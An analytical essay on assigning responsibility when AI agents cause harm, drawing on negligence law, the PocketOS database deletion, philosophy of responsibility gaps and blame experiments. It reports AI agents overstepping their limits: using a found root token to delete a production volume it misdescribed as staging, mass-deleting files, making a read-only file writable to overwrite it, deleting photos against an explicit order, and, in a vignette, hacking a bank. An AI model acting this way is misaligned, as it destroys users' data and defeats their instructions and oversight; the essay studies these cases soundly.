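After an accident, it's easy to think of something each party could have done to prevent it. Nobody can take every precaution, so we need a way to tell which ones they should have taken. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm, a party should take the precaution when B is less than P × L. Courts use versions of this test to decide negligence claims, and it's also a sensible way to think about fault outside court. When a precaution prevents only part of the harm, we should compare its burden with the part it prevents.

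In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked instead who could have avoided the accident most cheaply. His principle places the loss on that party, now often called the cheapest cost avoider, to give it a reason to take the precaution. The principle singles out one party even when several fail Hand's test over the same accident. The cost of avoiding an accident includes finding out about the danger, so already knowing about it lowers a party's cost.

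Suppose a business gives an agent 2,000 tasks a year, and each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a deletion that costs $30,000. The numbers in this example are invented. The business should expect an average of 0.2 deletions and $6,000 in losses a year. It could use a restricted token that makes these deletions impossible, pay someone to approve the agent's actions, or keep a separate backup that reduces the cost of each deletion to $3,000.

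| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Approvals that catch half the errors | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Separate backup | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| Restricted token | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Each precaution passes Hand's test on its own. But once the business has the restricted token, an approver has no such deletions left to catch, so the $2,000 spent on approvals would be wasted. If the business has the backup instead, approvals would prevent only $300 of expected loss, so most of the $2,000 would be wasted. To show that a user was careless, a provider therefore has to show that the precaution the user didn't take was worth taking given the others already in place.

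Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability of a deletion, which users rarely know. If the chance were one in a million per task, the expected loss would be $60 a year, and even the $100 token would not be worth its cost. A user who believes a provider's safety claims may therefore skip a precaution that the provider, which knows the true rate, would recognise as worthwhile.

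The size of the harm should include losses to other people. If the $30,000 is only the business's own loss, and its customers would lose another $60,000, the expected loss is $18,000 a year. A business that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. PocketOS's customers bore much of the disruption in April and could not have prevented it.

In the PocketOS deletion, Railway seems to have been the party that could most easily have prevented permanent loss. It already had a working undo window on its website, it extended the window to the API within days, and the change protects all its customers whichever agent or model they use. Crane asked for something stronger, a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message. That could stop a deletion before it caused an outage, but it would also hold up the automated scripts that, as Abdelwahab points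 out, customers already run through the API. An undo window lets those scripts keep running, but it doesn't work for actions that can't be reversed later, such as sending an email.

### If the infrastructure provider offers no restricted token

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, but that the process didn't make the right kind obvious.

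Abdelwahab and Crane seem to be talking about different limits. Abdelwahab's tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do. If Crane needed to manage the domains of his live services, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab also mentions granular permissions, but describes them as designed for outside apps that act for a user. After the incident, a participant in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* still thought "Scoped API keys would be nice".

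In the invented example, a business that can't get a restricted token should still pay $300 for the backup. If it doesn't and then loses $30,000, the backup would have prevented $27,000 of that loss. The business has a good excuse for not using a restricted token, but not for having no backup.

The provider's share depends partly on how many customers it has. Suppose adding restricted tokens would cost $400,000 and would cut the total yearly cost for a customer who already keeps a backup from $900 to $100. With 1,000 such customers, the tokens would save $800,000 a year and pay for themselves in six months. With 100 customers, that would take five years, and the provider could reasonably do something simpler first, such as delaying deletions. A large provider can therefore be the cheapest avoider even when its precaution costs over a thousand times as much as the user's.

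PocketOS could also have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it, which would have taken a few minutes. But people would have thought to do this only if they knew that an agent might look through unrelated files for a credential and use it. After the publicity about PocketOS, users have less excuse for not knowing this.

Infrastructure providers also have less excuse for assuming that agents will use the route designed for them. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions and leaves no token on the user's computer. He claims that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". But an agent that finds a powerful token elsewhere on the computer could still call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did.

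### What a human approver can do

Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". According to ICAEW, he was monitoring the agent when it deleted the database but could do nothing about it. In another case, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000. Summer Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw from her phone failed, which shows that even a prompt reaction may not be enough.

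A confirmation step deals with the problem of speed by making the agent wait, but the approver still has to recognise a bad request. At PocketOS, the request would have shown `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, a string of letters and numbers. The word `volumeDelete` might have alarmed Crane, but nothing in the request would have shown that the volume held production data. Someone who assumed, as the agent said it had, that the volume belonged to staging might have approved the deletion. Railway could have given a much more informative warning than Cursor could by displaying the command, because Railway's systems could have shown which service used the volume.

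The number of requests makes it harder for the approver to prevent harm. Suppose each of the 2,000 yearly tasks in the invented example produces ten requests for approval. The approver would then see 20,000 requests a year, and a disastrous one about once every five years. At $60 an hour, a budget of $2,000 pays for 33 hours of the approver's time, or six seconds per request. Spending a minute on each would cost $20,000, far more than the $6,000 at stake.

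People who approve harmless requests all day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Planting some harmful requests and counting how many the approver accepts would be a better measure of how serious it is than the approval rate. The approval rate can't distinguish between someone who accepts 99% of requests without reading them and someone who reads carefully when 99% of the requests are harmless.

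Asking less often can make approvals cheaper and more effective. If the software in the example asked only about the 1% of actions that could destroy something, the approver would see 200 requests a year, and reviewing each for a minute would cost $200 in total. Even if this caught only half the errors, it would prevent $3,000 of expected loss. This approach depends on the software recognising which actions are destructive, and it could easily miss a destructive web request sent with curl. Some departures from instructions don't look destructive at the time, such as a small edit to a file the user had put off limits.

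If an agent constantly asks for approval, its provider can't put all the blame on users who approve requests without reading them or turn them off. The provider designed the requests and can see in its records how often and how quickly people accept them. The user still made a choice, and turning off a rare, specific warning about deleting live data is a much worse one.

### Making the agent provider answer for acts outside its scope

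In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that responsibility for a risk should be assigned in advance to whoever is best able to prevent or monitor it. They don't claim that their economic model proves this rule. The paper is mainly about whether online platforms should be able to block agents that users have authorised to operate their accounts, and they argue that platforms should have to accept agents that meet certified standards.

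Under their proposal, the agent provider is responsible for acts outside the scope the user authorised. The platform is responsible for, among other things, negligence in its basic authentication or the security of its interface. The user is responsible for deliberate misuse, such as fraudulent instructions, and for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". They also want users to separately confirm high-risk actions, including deleting important data.

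If these rules had applied to PocketOS, Cursor would have been primarily responsible, because nobody had authorised the agent to delete a volume. Railway might have shared responsibility if its unrestricted token and instant deletion counted as negligent security. By Crane's account, there was no warning for him to override, so he would have had no responsibility, even though he had left the token in a file and had no recent backup elsewhere.

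That result is too generous to the user. Cursor couldn't have known that Crane's only recent backups were on the volume the agent deleted, and he could have protected himself cheaply. A better rule would keep the provider primarily responsible for acts outside the agent's scope, but reduce its share where the user had skipped an obvious and inexpensive precaution. The proposal does let everyone know the starting point beforehand, and it gives agent providers a reason to build the checks that users can't build themselves.

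The word "knowingly" would be hard to apply. A user who reads "This will delete your live customer database" and clicks "yes" has knowingly overridden a warning. But a user arguably hasn't done so if the deletion was the eightieth request they approved that afternoon and they were shown a line of code that didn't mention the database. A provider that wants to rely on a user's approval should therefore have to show that it told the user, in the request, what the action would destroy.

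## Who is morally responsible

Philosophers usually hold that a party deserves blame only if it had control over what happened and either knew what might follow or was careless in not knowing. The party that could most easily have prevented a harm therefore doesn't always deserve the blame for it. A company might have been able to block a certain kind of deletion with a few lines of code, yet have had no reason to think of doing so.

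The conditions don't have to hold at the moment of the harm. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, describes a driver who kills a pedestrian after somebody secretly drugs his drink. We excuse him because he had no control and didn't know of the danger. A driver who gets drunk by choice has no more control than the first driver when he hits the pedestrian, but we blame him because he had control when he chose to drink and knew that driving drunk is dangerous. People who hand a task to an AI agent also give up control over what happens next, so we should judge them mainly by what they knew and could do when they handed it over.

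The main positions on responsibility are easier to compare using one invented case. A wedding photographer asks an agent to sort a drive of clients' pictures into folders. She writes, "Do not delete any photographs." The agent deletes the photographs of one couple's wedding, and the drive held the only copies. She had used the agent for similar jobs for months without trouble. She could have taken a couple of minutes to lock the originals against changes, but the product never prompted her to. The agent provider knew from its records that the agent occasionally deleted files users had told it to keep, but had told customers only that AI can make mistakes.

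### The responsibility gap

The idea that nobody might meet the conditions for blame goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias published *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how its product will behave, usually in a manual, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, we hold the person who lit it responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

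Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. The programmer of conventional software wrote every instruction and could find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designers can only test how it behaves. A machine that keeps learning in use also changes after it leaves the factory, and has to make mistakes to learn. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do in a particular situation, and neither has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias thinks we can't do without such machines, so we will face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, and treated the lack of anyone to hold responsible as a reason not to use them.

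On this view, nobody is to blame for the couple's loss, because neither the photographer nor the provider could have foreseen that this run would go wrong. But the argument fits her agent less well than it fits Matthias's examples, because the model behind an agent typically stays the same between updates and only its context changes. The older rule about manuals may also still apply. If the provider sold the agent as something customers can direct in plain English, deleting what a customer said to keep is like the candle exploding, and the provider is responsible.

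Matthias also asks for more foresight than blame normally requires. He acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer may know how its machines behave statistically, for example that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, but dismisses this because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. Yet we blame a drunk driver for taking a risk even though he doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one. The provider couldn't have known whose photographs its agent would delete, but it knew enough to warn customers or to keep deleted files for a month. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main point in the photographer's case.

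Matthias has since talked about the problem in more political terms. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". The problem he describes there sounds more like difficulty holding responsible people to account than a lack of responsible people.

### What a disobeyed order adds

Most of the harms in Matthias's examples surprise everyone. A lift that adapts to traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and injures a child. Nobody had told either machine not to do what it did. The exception is a system that diagnoses lung cancer. Its programmer expects some false alarms and accepts them so that the system will miss fewer cancers.

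The photographer, in contrast, named the harm in advance and tried to prevent it. This helps her because it shows that she cared about the pictures, but it also means she can't claim she never thought an agent might delete photographs. She may not have known how likely the agent was to delete them after she had forbidden it. If she reasonably thought the chance was negligible, she didn't knowingly take much of a risk. If she knew that agents break such instructions fairly often, her order is evidence that she understood the danger and relied on a weak protection against it.

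An order also complicates the question of control, because it is a good way to control an agent only when it works. A dog owner who shouts "stay" controls a well-trained dog but not an untrained one, though the owner does the same thing in both cases. The provider had tested its agent and knew how well the agent followed orders.

### Could the agent take the blame?

If the agent itself could bear the blame, there would be no responsibility gap, but most philosophers deny that it can. Khomkhunsorn argues that AI systems lack moral competence and sensitivity to moral reasons, and compares them with young children and pets, whom we also exempt from blame. A person who destroys a couple's wedding pictures can grasp what the pictures meant to them, feel bad about it and resolve to be more careful, while an agent can produce a convincing apology without doing any of this.

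People get angry with agents anyway, as Jason Lemkin did when he wrote in capitals. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) asks whether this is as misplaced as being angry with a car that breaks down. It is easier to get angry with an agent than with a car because an agent replies. But its replies would do little for the couple, who want someone to recognise what they lost and to have a reason to prevent it from happening again.

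John Danaher's ethical behaviourism is a dissenting theory. It holds that if an AI system behaves in much the same way as beings with moral status, such as people, we should grant it moral status too. In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, a 2025 workshop paper, Fisher takes this to imply that some AI agents are moral agents and can be accountable for what they do. He rejects the theory, partly because acting well involves acting for the right reasons, and behaviour alone doesn't show what the reasons were. The step from moral status to blame is also doubtful, since babies have moral status and we don't blame them.

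Fisher proposes instead that an AI agent is accountable only within a fiction, much as the living room floor is lava only in a children's game. The developers write the fiction and can specify when "the agent" is responsible and when a developer, deployer or user is, which could help a company organise its procedures. But the couple never agreed to the fiction, and the company writing it has an obvious interest in blaming the agent. If the photographer complained and the provider replied that its agent accepted full responsibility, she would rightly ask who was going to remedy the problem.

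Some writers treat a person and an AI system as a single unit that can be responsible, an approach that Khomkhunsorn mentions but doesn't adopt. The approach seems natural when a surgeon uses a robot to do what the surgeon intends. It is much harder to apply when a system disobeys an order, because the unit would then be responsible for an act that went against the person's instructions.

Newer work often assigns responsibility to people. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI systems with artificial servants of myth, such as Talos and the Golem, and locates responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". It describes failures of AI ethics as failures of governance that result from how people design systems and arrange accountability. This is a sensible corrective to talk of rogue agents, but it doesn't identify which people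 are to blame.

### Several gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, or who deserves blame. The second is in moral accountability, the ordinary duty to explain yourself to others, which is hard to fulfil if you don't understand what your own system did. The third is in public accountability, the duty of officials to explain their decisions to the public. The fourth is in active responsibility, where people who design or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

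In their view, long before learning machines, it was already hard to blame any one person for harms that many people in a large bureaucracy or corporation contributed to. AI adds more contributors and makes their combined effect harder to predict.

Applying this to the photographer gives a more detailed answer than Matthias's account does. She can tell the couple what she instructed, but not why the agent deleted the pictures, because the provider has the logs. That is a problem of moral accountability, and the provider could largely fix it by showing her what happened. If a town's registry office had lost marriage records in the same way, there would also be a problem of public accountability. No one would be taking active responsibility if the provider's engineers thought deletions were the user's responsibility while the photographer assumed the software handled them.

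Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people who understand a system's limits can be culpable for using it anyway. Their examples include a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that kills civilians, and a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. Such people "could and should have known better". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less power over management decisions. The photographer's provider resembles the car company because its managers had the failure records and decided to sell the agent without disclosing them.

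It is less clear that all four problems are gaps. If an engineer knows she ought to test for forbidden deletions and doesn't bother, she is responsible. Describing her failure as a gap in active responsibility makes it sound like a feature of the technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could reply that "gap" describes a pattern across an industry, which no one person's failure explains. Such a pattern is a good reason to change training and incentives, but it shouldn't reduce the blame on people who neglected a duty they understood.

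*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The photographer's case seems to involve problems of both knowledge and control. If nobody kept the logs, someone may be to blame but impossible to identify. And the person who gave the order wasn't the one who could make the software enforce it. These problems need different remedies, since better records would help only with the first.

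Khomkhunsorn accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility but denies that there is a gap in blame. He particularly worries that people who rely heavily on AI stop experiencing its results as their own. A photographer who says "the agent lost your pictures" may sincerely feel that the loss had little to do with her. This feeling doesn't release her from any duty, but it might stop her from checking the next job.

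### No gap, because someone took the risk

Those who deny that there is a gap in blame can argue that whenever blame is called for, there is someone to blame. Either somebody took an unreasonable risk, in which case we can blame that person, or nobody did, in which case the harm was an accident and there is no blame to assign.

Khomkhunsorn lists Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, and also Peter Königs, among the philosophers who think our ordinary ways of assigning responsibility still apply to AI. In his own version of this view, partial or indirect control is enough for blame, whereas he thinks Matthias requires full and direct control. He also says that using AI where it clearly endangers life carries foreseeable risks, so the people who decide to do so can seldom plead ignorance. But when nobody intended the harm, nobody was negligent or reckless, and the accident was beyond anyone's control,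 he thinks it would be wrong to insist on finding someone to blame.

On these facts, the provider seems blameworthy for the couple's loss, because it knew about the deletions and neither warned its customers nor built in a way to undo them. The photographer is also somewhat to blame, though more for keeping only one copy of the wedding pictures than for trusting the instruction. A disk failure could have destroyed them just as easily. If the provider had disclosed the rate of deletions and kept deleted files for a month, and the photographer had kept a second copy that burned in a fire the same night, the loss would be an accident for which nobody was to blame.

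The argument works only if we can tell which risks are unreasonable. Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. We accept this if people took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Simpson and Müller take for granted the point in dispute, that we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. They also object to leaving the standard to engineers, who may honestly believe they did everything anyone could expect when the rest of society would disagree.

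The lack of a settled standard for agents is a serious difficulty in hard cases, but the photographer's case isn't hard. Even without a standard, it is clear that a company ought to tell customers if it knows its product destroys things they asked it to keep. We would need a standard to decide a harder case, such as whether a provider that disclosed a failure rate of one in 50,000 should have spent another year reducing it.

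A second difficulty is that the blame may be much smaller than the harm. The photographer's lapse was common, and perhaps each person at the provider made only a small mistake, but the couple's loss is permanent. Khomkhunsorn cites an earlier paper by Danaher on the "retribution gap", the mismatch between people's strong desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. But blame should depend on what people did wrong, and terrible consequences don't turn a small fault into a large one. The mismatch is a reason to guard against scapegoating. The photographer is the obvious scapegoat because she is the only person in the story whom the couple have met.

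Königs may not belong with those who deny that responsibility gaps exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, reads him as accepting that autonomous robots create gaps but denying that the gaps are a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to talk about calamities that don't bother anyone. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a handbook chapter, separates the two positions. That seems wise, because someone who denies the gap will look for the person who took the risk, while someone who accepts the gap and doesn't consider it a problem may see no need to look.

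### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that harm caused by AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He means responsibility in the sense of answerability. People are answerable for a harm when others can properly ask them to account for their part in it. In his view, people are answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

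Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. We don't blame him, but he would wrong the parents if he told them that the death was unlucky and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he took care and that it wasn't enough. Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason you fail to act on remains a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry.

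The photographer, the agent provider and the model developer are all answerable for the couple's loss, because each contributed to it and had some obligation to guard against it. On Kiener's view, adding another party doesn't make the others less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. But he does exclude people who didn't actually contribute. Suppose the photographer's assistant had scheduled a script that would have wiped the same folder that night. The pictures would have been lost anyway, but the assistant isn't answerable for their loss, because the agent deleted them first.

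Kiener sees a dilemma in this abundance. Making everyone answer is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. The dilemma seems less severe in the photographer's case, because people can start with whomever they dealt with. The couple can ask the photographer, she can ask the provider, and the provider can ask the developer. Each has a relationship that entitles them to an answer, so the choice isn't arbitrary. The couple also don't need to hear from every engineer if the company answers fully for its engineers.

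Critics may object that answerability is a poor substitute for blame and leaves the gap they were worried about open. Kiener replies that once people can reliably get answers from those who contributed to a harm, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. But a provider could send an explanation to every customer whose files it lost and change nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. If answers replace blame, something else has to supply that incentive. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that part of this dispute is about how much importance reactions such as resentment should have in our thinking about responsibility, and not about AI.

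### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think people connected with a harm should take responsibility for it even if they don't deserve blame. Khomkhunsorn mentions Goetze's account of "vicarious responsibility", under which the people involved in developing and operating an AI system can be responsible for what it does. The usual comparison would be with parents who apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window. Nyholm and Lang defend a voluntary version for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect. They argue that the relevant parties should take on some responsibility even when they are "not, strictly speaking, blameworthy".

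Jer Crane did something like this when he spent a day helping PocketOS's customers rebuild their bookings. They needed his help whether or not he was to blame. The photographer could likewise ask the couple's guests for their pictures, return her fee and offer to photograph an anniversary. The provider could pay a specialist to try to recover the drive. None of them would first have to settle who was at fault, which might take months.

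Kiener defends a related idea, that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. He acknowledges the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. He replies that people who contributed were already answerable, and that stepping forward makes it fair for others to hold them responsible.

A more practical weakness of voluntary responsibility is that the parties with the most reason to accept it can decline. A small business that depends on its customers' goodwill will often volunteer, as Crane did, while a large company with a legal department may not. If we praise those who take responsibility and ask nothing of those who don't, the most conscientious party may bear costs that somebody else should. Voluntary responsibility is therefore most useful as a first response to the person harmed, and it shouldn't end the inquiry into who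 was at fault.

### Gaps worth accepting

According to Kiener, Danaher and Königs argue that responsibility gaps aren't a problem. The title of Danaher's 2022 article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, indicates that he has tragic choices in mind, where every option sacrifices something important and the person who chooses has to live with the choice. Machines could relieve people of some of these choices, but only if we don't blame those people for what the machine chose.

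Suppose the photographer's drive was failing and there was time to save the photographs from only one of two weddings. She might let software choose, and it would be harsh to blame her for the choice. But in the actual case she faced no such dilemma, because all the photographs could have survived, and she had said they should. So even if Danaher is right about tragic choices, his argument gives us no reason to accept a responsibility gap when an agent breaks a clear prohibition.

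Delegating a tragic choice relieves the person who would have made it, but the couple whose pictures the software sacrificed lose the chance to hear a person explain why. A provider might also be tempted to present ordinary carelessness as a tragic trade-off between safety and usefulness. We should accept that description only if the provider can show that it could not have offered both at reasonable cost.

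### "I told it not to"

How good an excuse is depends on the accusation. If the couple suspect that the photographer didn't care about their pictures, her instruction is a very good answer. If they say she didn't take proper care of the pictures, it is only a partial answer, because she did something to protect them but it may not have been enough.

Who is making the accusation also matters. The photographer can base a complaint against the provider on "I told it not to", because she used the product as the provider invited her to, gave it a clear instruction, and it did the opposite. She doesn't have to prove that she was perfectly careful. The provider may fairly reply that she should have kept another copy, but that only reduces its share of the blame.

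But the couple never dealt with the agent or its provider. They entrusted their pictures to the photographer, and she decided what to do with them. Suppose she had given the only prints to a courier and told him not to leave them in his van overnight. If he did and a thief took them, the couple could still ask why she chose that courier and why there was only one set. Much of the blame would pass to the courier, though, because he is a person who understood her instruction and ignored it. None of the blame can pass to the agent, and some can pass to the provider only as far as the provider was at fault. The photographer's instruction to the agent doesn't by itself reduce what she owes the couple.

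So she owes them an explanation, which should include the instruction she gave, as well as an apology and whatever help she can give. She would wrong them if she mentioned the instruction and did nothing more, much as the lorry driver would wrong the child's parents by calling the death bad luck. But it would be unfair to her if they treated her as though she had deleted the pictures herself.

How much the excuse reduces her blame depends on how reasonable it was for her to rely on the instruction. Months of good results count in her favour, up to a point. The excuse would be weaker if the agent had broken a similar instruction the week before, or if she had also told it not to stop until it had filed every picture, since that pressure makes violations more likely. Summer Yue's case falls in between, because she had seen weeks of good results but, as a specialist, also had reasons for doubt.

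"The user" can also be two people. For example, a studio owner might require an employee to use the agent, and the employee might type the prohibition. The employee is almost fully excused, because they had no say over the product or the backups and did the sensible thing they could. The owner doesn't have the same excuse, because the owner chose the product and decided how the studio would store its pictures.

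Companies make a similar excuse when they say that the agent acted autonomously. According to an article published by AIhub, this draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. That criticism applies to Railway's chief executive, who blamed a "rogue customer AI" for a deletion that his company's design had made instant. The article also warns of an "accountability vacuum", in which agents act faster than people can intervene and no one party controls every step. Both points are true, but a provider knows them before it releases an agent, so they justify installing protections more than they excuse lacking them.

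### When giving an order is careless

Even if the photographer's order shows that she foresaw the danger, she would not have been less to blame if she had said nothing. The order made the deletion less likely, and a photographer who hands over a client's only pictures without considering deletion is more careless. Because she gave the order, we can't accuse her of failing to think about the risk, but we can ask why she relied on an instruction when she could have locked the folder.

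Removing an agent's permission to delete files prevents deletion whether or not the model follows instructions. It is fair to call a user careless for relying on instructions alone when the user knows, or ought to know, that a permission can be removed, when removing it takes little effort and doesn't interfere with the task, and when the harm would be serious and hard to undo. The photographer's agent didn't need to delete anything to sort her pictures, because it could have made sorted copies and left the originals alone. A software engineer who made the same choice would deserve more criticism than she does, because engineers work with permissions every day, while she may think that telling the agent is how one sets them, a belief the product's plain-English interface encourages.

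Sometimes a user can't replace an instruction with a limit on the agent's permissions. If the photographer wants the agent to delete duplicates but keep every original, it needs permission to delete files, though she can make a copy first. If she wants it to answer email, permissions can't make it tactful with the bride's mother, so she has to rely on instructions or read the replies before they go out. Lemkin couldn't have removed his agent's access to a live database because he didn't know it had that access. Restrictions also give little protection if the agent can remove them, as one did when it made a read-only file writable and overwrote it.

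People can also give an order so that they have an excuse when it is broken. A delivery manager who tells drivers to obey the speed limit, then sets a schedule they can meet only by speeding, can't escape blame for a crash by citing the order. A business does much the same if it tells its agent never to contact customers without approval, but sets a target the agent can meet only by contacting them and assigns nobody to give approval. The instruction is then evidence against the business, because it shows that the business knew about the danger.

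Providers also give agents instructions. A provider might write "never run destructive commands" in the hidden text at the start of every session but leave the agent able to run them. The photographer made the same choice, but the provider makes it for all its customers at once, has records showing how often such instructions fail, and employs people who know how to block the commands.

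## How people assign blame in experiments

Most people who hear about an incident with an AI agent form a view of who was to blame before asking what each party knew or could have done. Psychologists study these quick judgments with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating each party. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) points out that courts often use common sense to decide what legally caused a harm, so a jury's intuitions can affect who pays. Professional judges and investigators share these intuitions and can correct for them only if they know which way the intuitions bias their judgment.

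### The hacked bank accounts

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with British and American participants, all based on the same invented crime. In the first, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He didn't mention a bank or anything illegal. The system decided to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lost millions of dollars. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause (80.4 versus 42.2) and as better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 versus 38.1).

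Participants' average blame rating for Brown was a moderate 45, but the standard deviation was almost 35 points. Some must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all, so a jury drawn from this group would probably start out divided.

The second study varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, his blame rating rose to 86.7, while the AI's was only 47.4. When he asked only for money, the ratings were close to those in the first study. In a third version, Brown merely told the AI about his political plans, and the AI chose both to seek money and to hack the bank. Participants blamed him about as much for mentioning his plans (49) as for giving the AI a task (50), which is hard to justify.

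Carro and Lagnado conclude that people look for whoever freely chose the harmful act, even if someone else was closer to the harm. The wording of the stories may also have affected whom participants blamed. In the version with the illegal order, Brown is "a malicious user", while in the version with the harmless goal, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". News reports about agents that "go rogue" may influence readers in the same way. Readers might blame the AI less if the same event were reported as a program running a command generated by a language model.

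### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third study, the AI gave Brown the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the average blame for each role when a human filled it and when the AI did.

| Role in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to generate money | 50 | 26 |
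| Was asked for money and chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more in every role. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found a similar but smaller difference when a robot, a person and a company made the same decision. Participants blamed the company about as much as the person, which suggests that an agent provider can't expect milder judgment just for being an organisation. Participants blamed the robot less when its decision led to harm than when it didn't, although people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes.

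The role swap is a weaker comparison than it appears in the table. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the groups' average ages were 38 and 45. The stories also differ in more than who plays which role, because people build AI systems to carry out requests, while a person who reads "generate money quickly" on a screen has no reason to obey.

Comparing a person who delegates to an AI with one who delegates to another person would be more helpful for judging users, but the role swap doesn't include that comparison. We therefore can't tell from it whether Brown's 50 points reflect his use of an AI, or whether people would blame anyone whose request for quick money led to a crime.

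### How many culprits the story names

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, which experts said could have anticipated the problem. Participants gave the developer 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown's rating as a cause was 38.1, down from 50.9 in the earlier version that didn't mention a developer, and his blame rating fell by a similar amount. The AI's ratings didn't change significantly.

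Carro and Lagnado take this to mean that adding a human party takes responsibility away from other humans but not from the AI. The evidence for that is weak. The drop in Brown's causal rating only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040), and the AI's rating also fell, from 79.5 to 73.3. The two drops did not differ significantly when tested directly. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, neither his causal rating nor his blame dropped significantly.

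The new story also changed how the AI was supervised. Brown left it alone while he went grocery shopping, and the developer said that it expected users to provide "continuous and attentive oversight". Yet Brown's blame didn't increase. This suggests that participants were unimpressed by a developer that skipped its own tests and then relied on its customers to keep watch, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

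The fifth study changed only how the story described the AI. It divided the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's request was the same and nobody new had done anything wrong, but his blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. The same effect could distort judgments of real incidents. One account of the PocketOS deletion might say that "an AI" deleted the database, while another might describe Claude, Cursor and Railway's API in turn. Readers of the second might blame Jer Crane less, even if both accounts said the same about what he did.

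The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answers. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they think of it as having a human-like mind. In some of the experiments, Joo encouraged this by giving the AI a name, an age and hobbies. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, this led participants to blame the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. A company that gives its agent a friendly name and personality may therefore receive a smaller share of the blame, even if it behaved no better.

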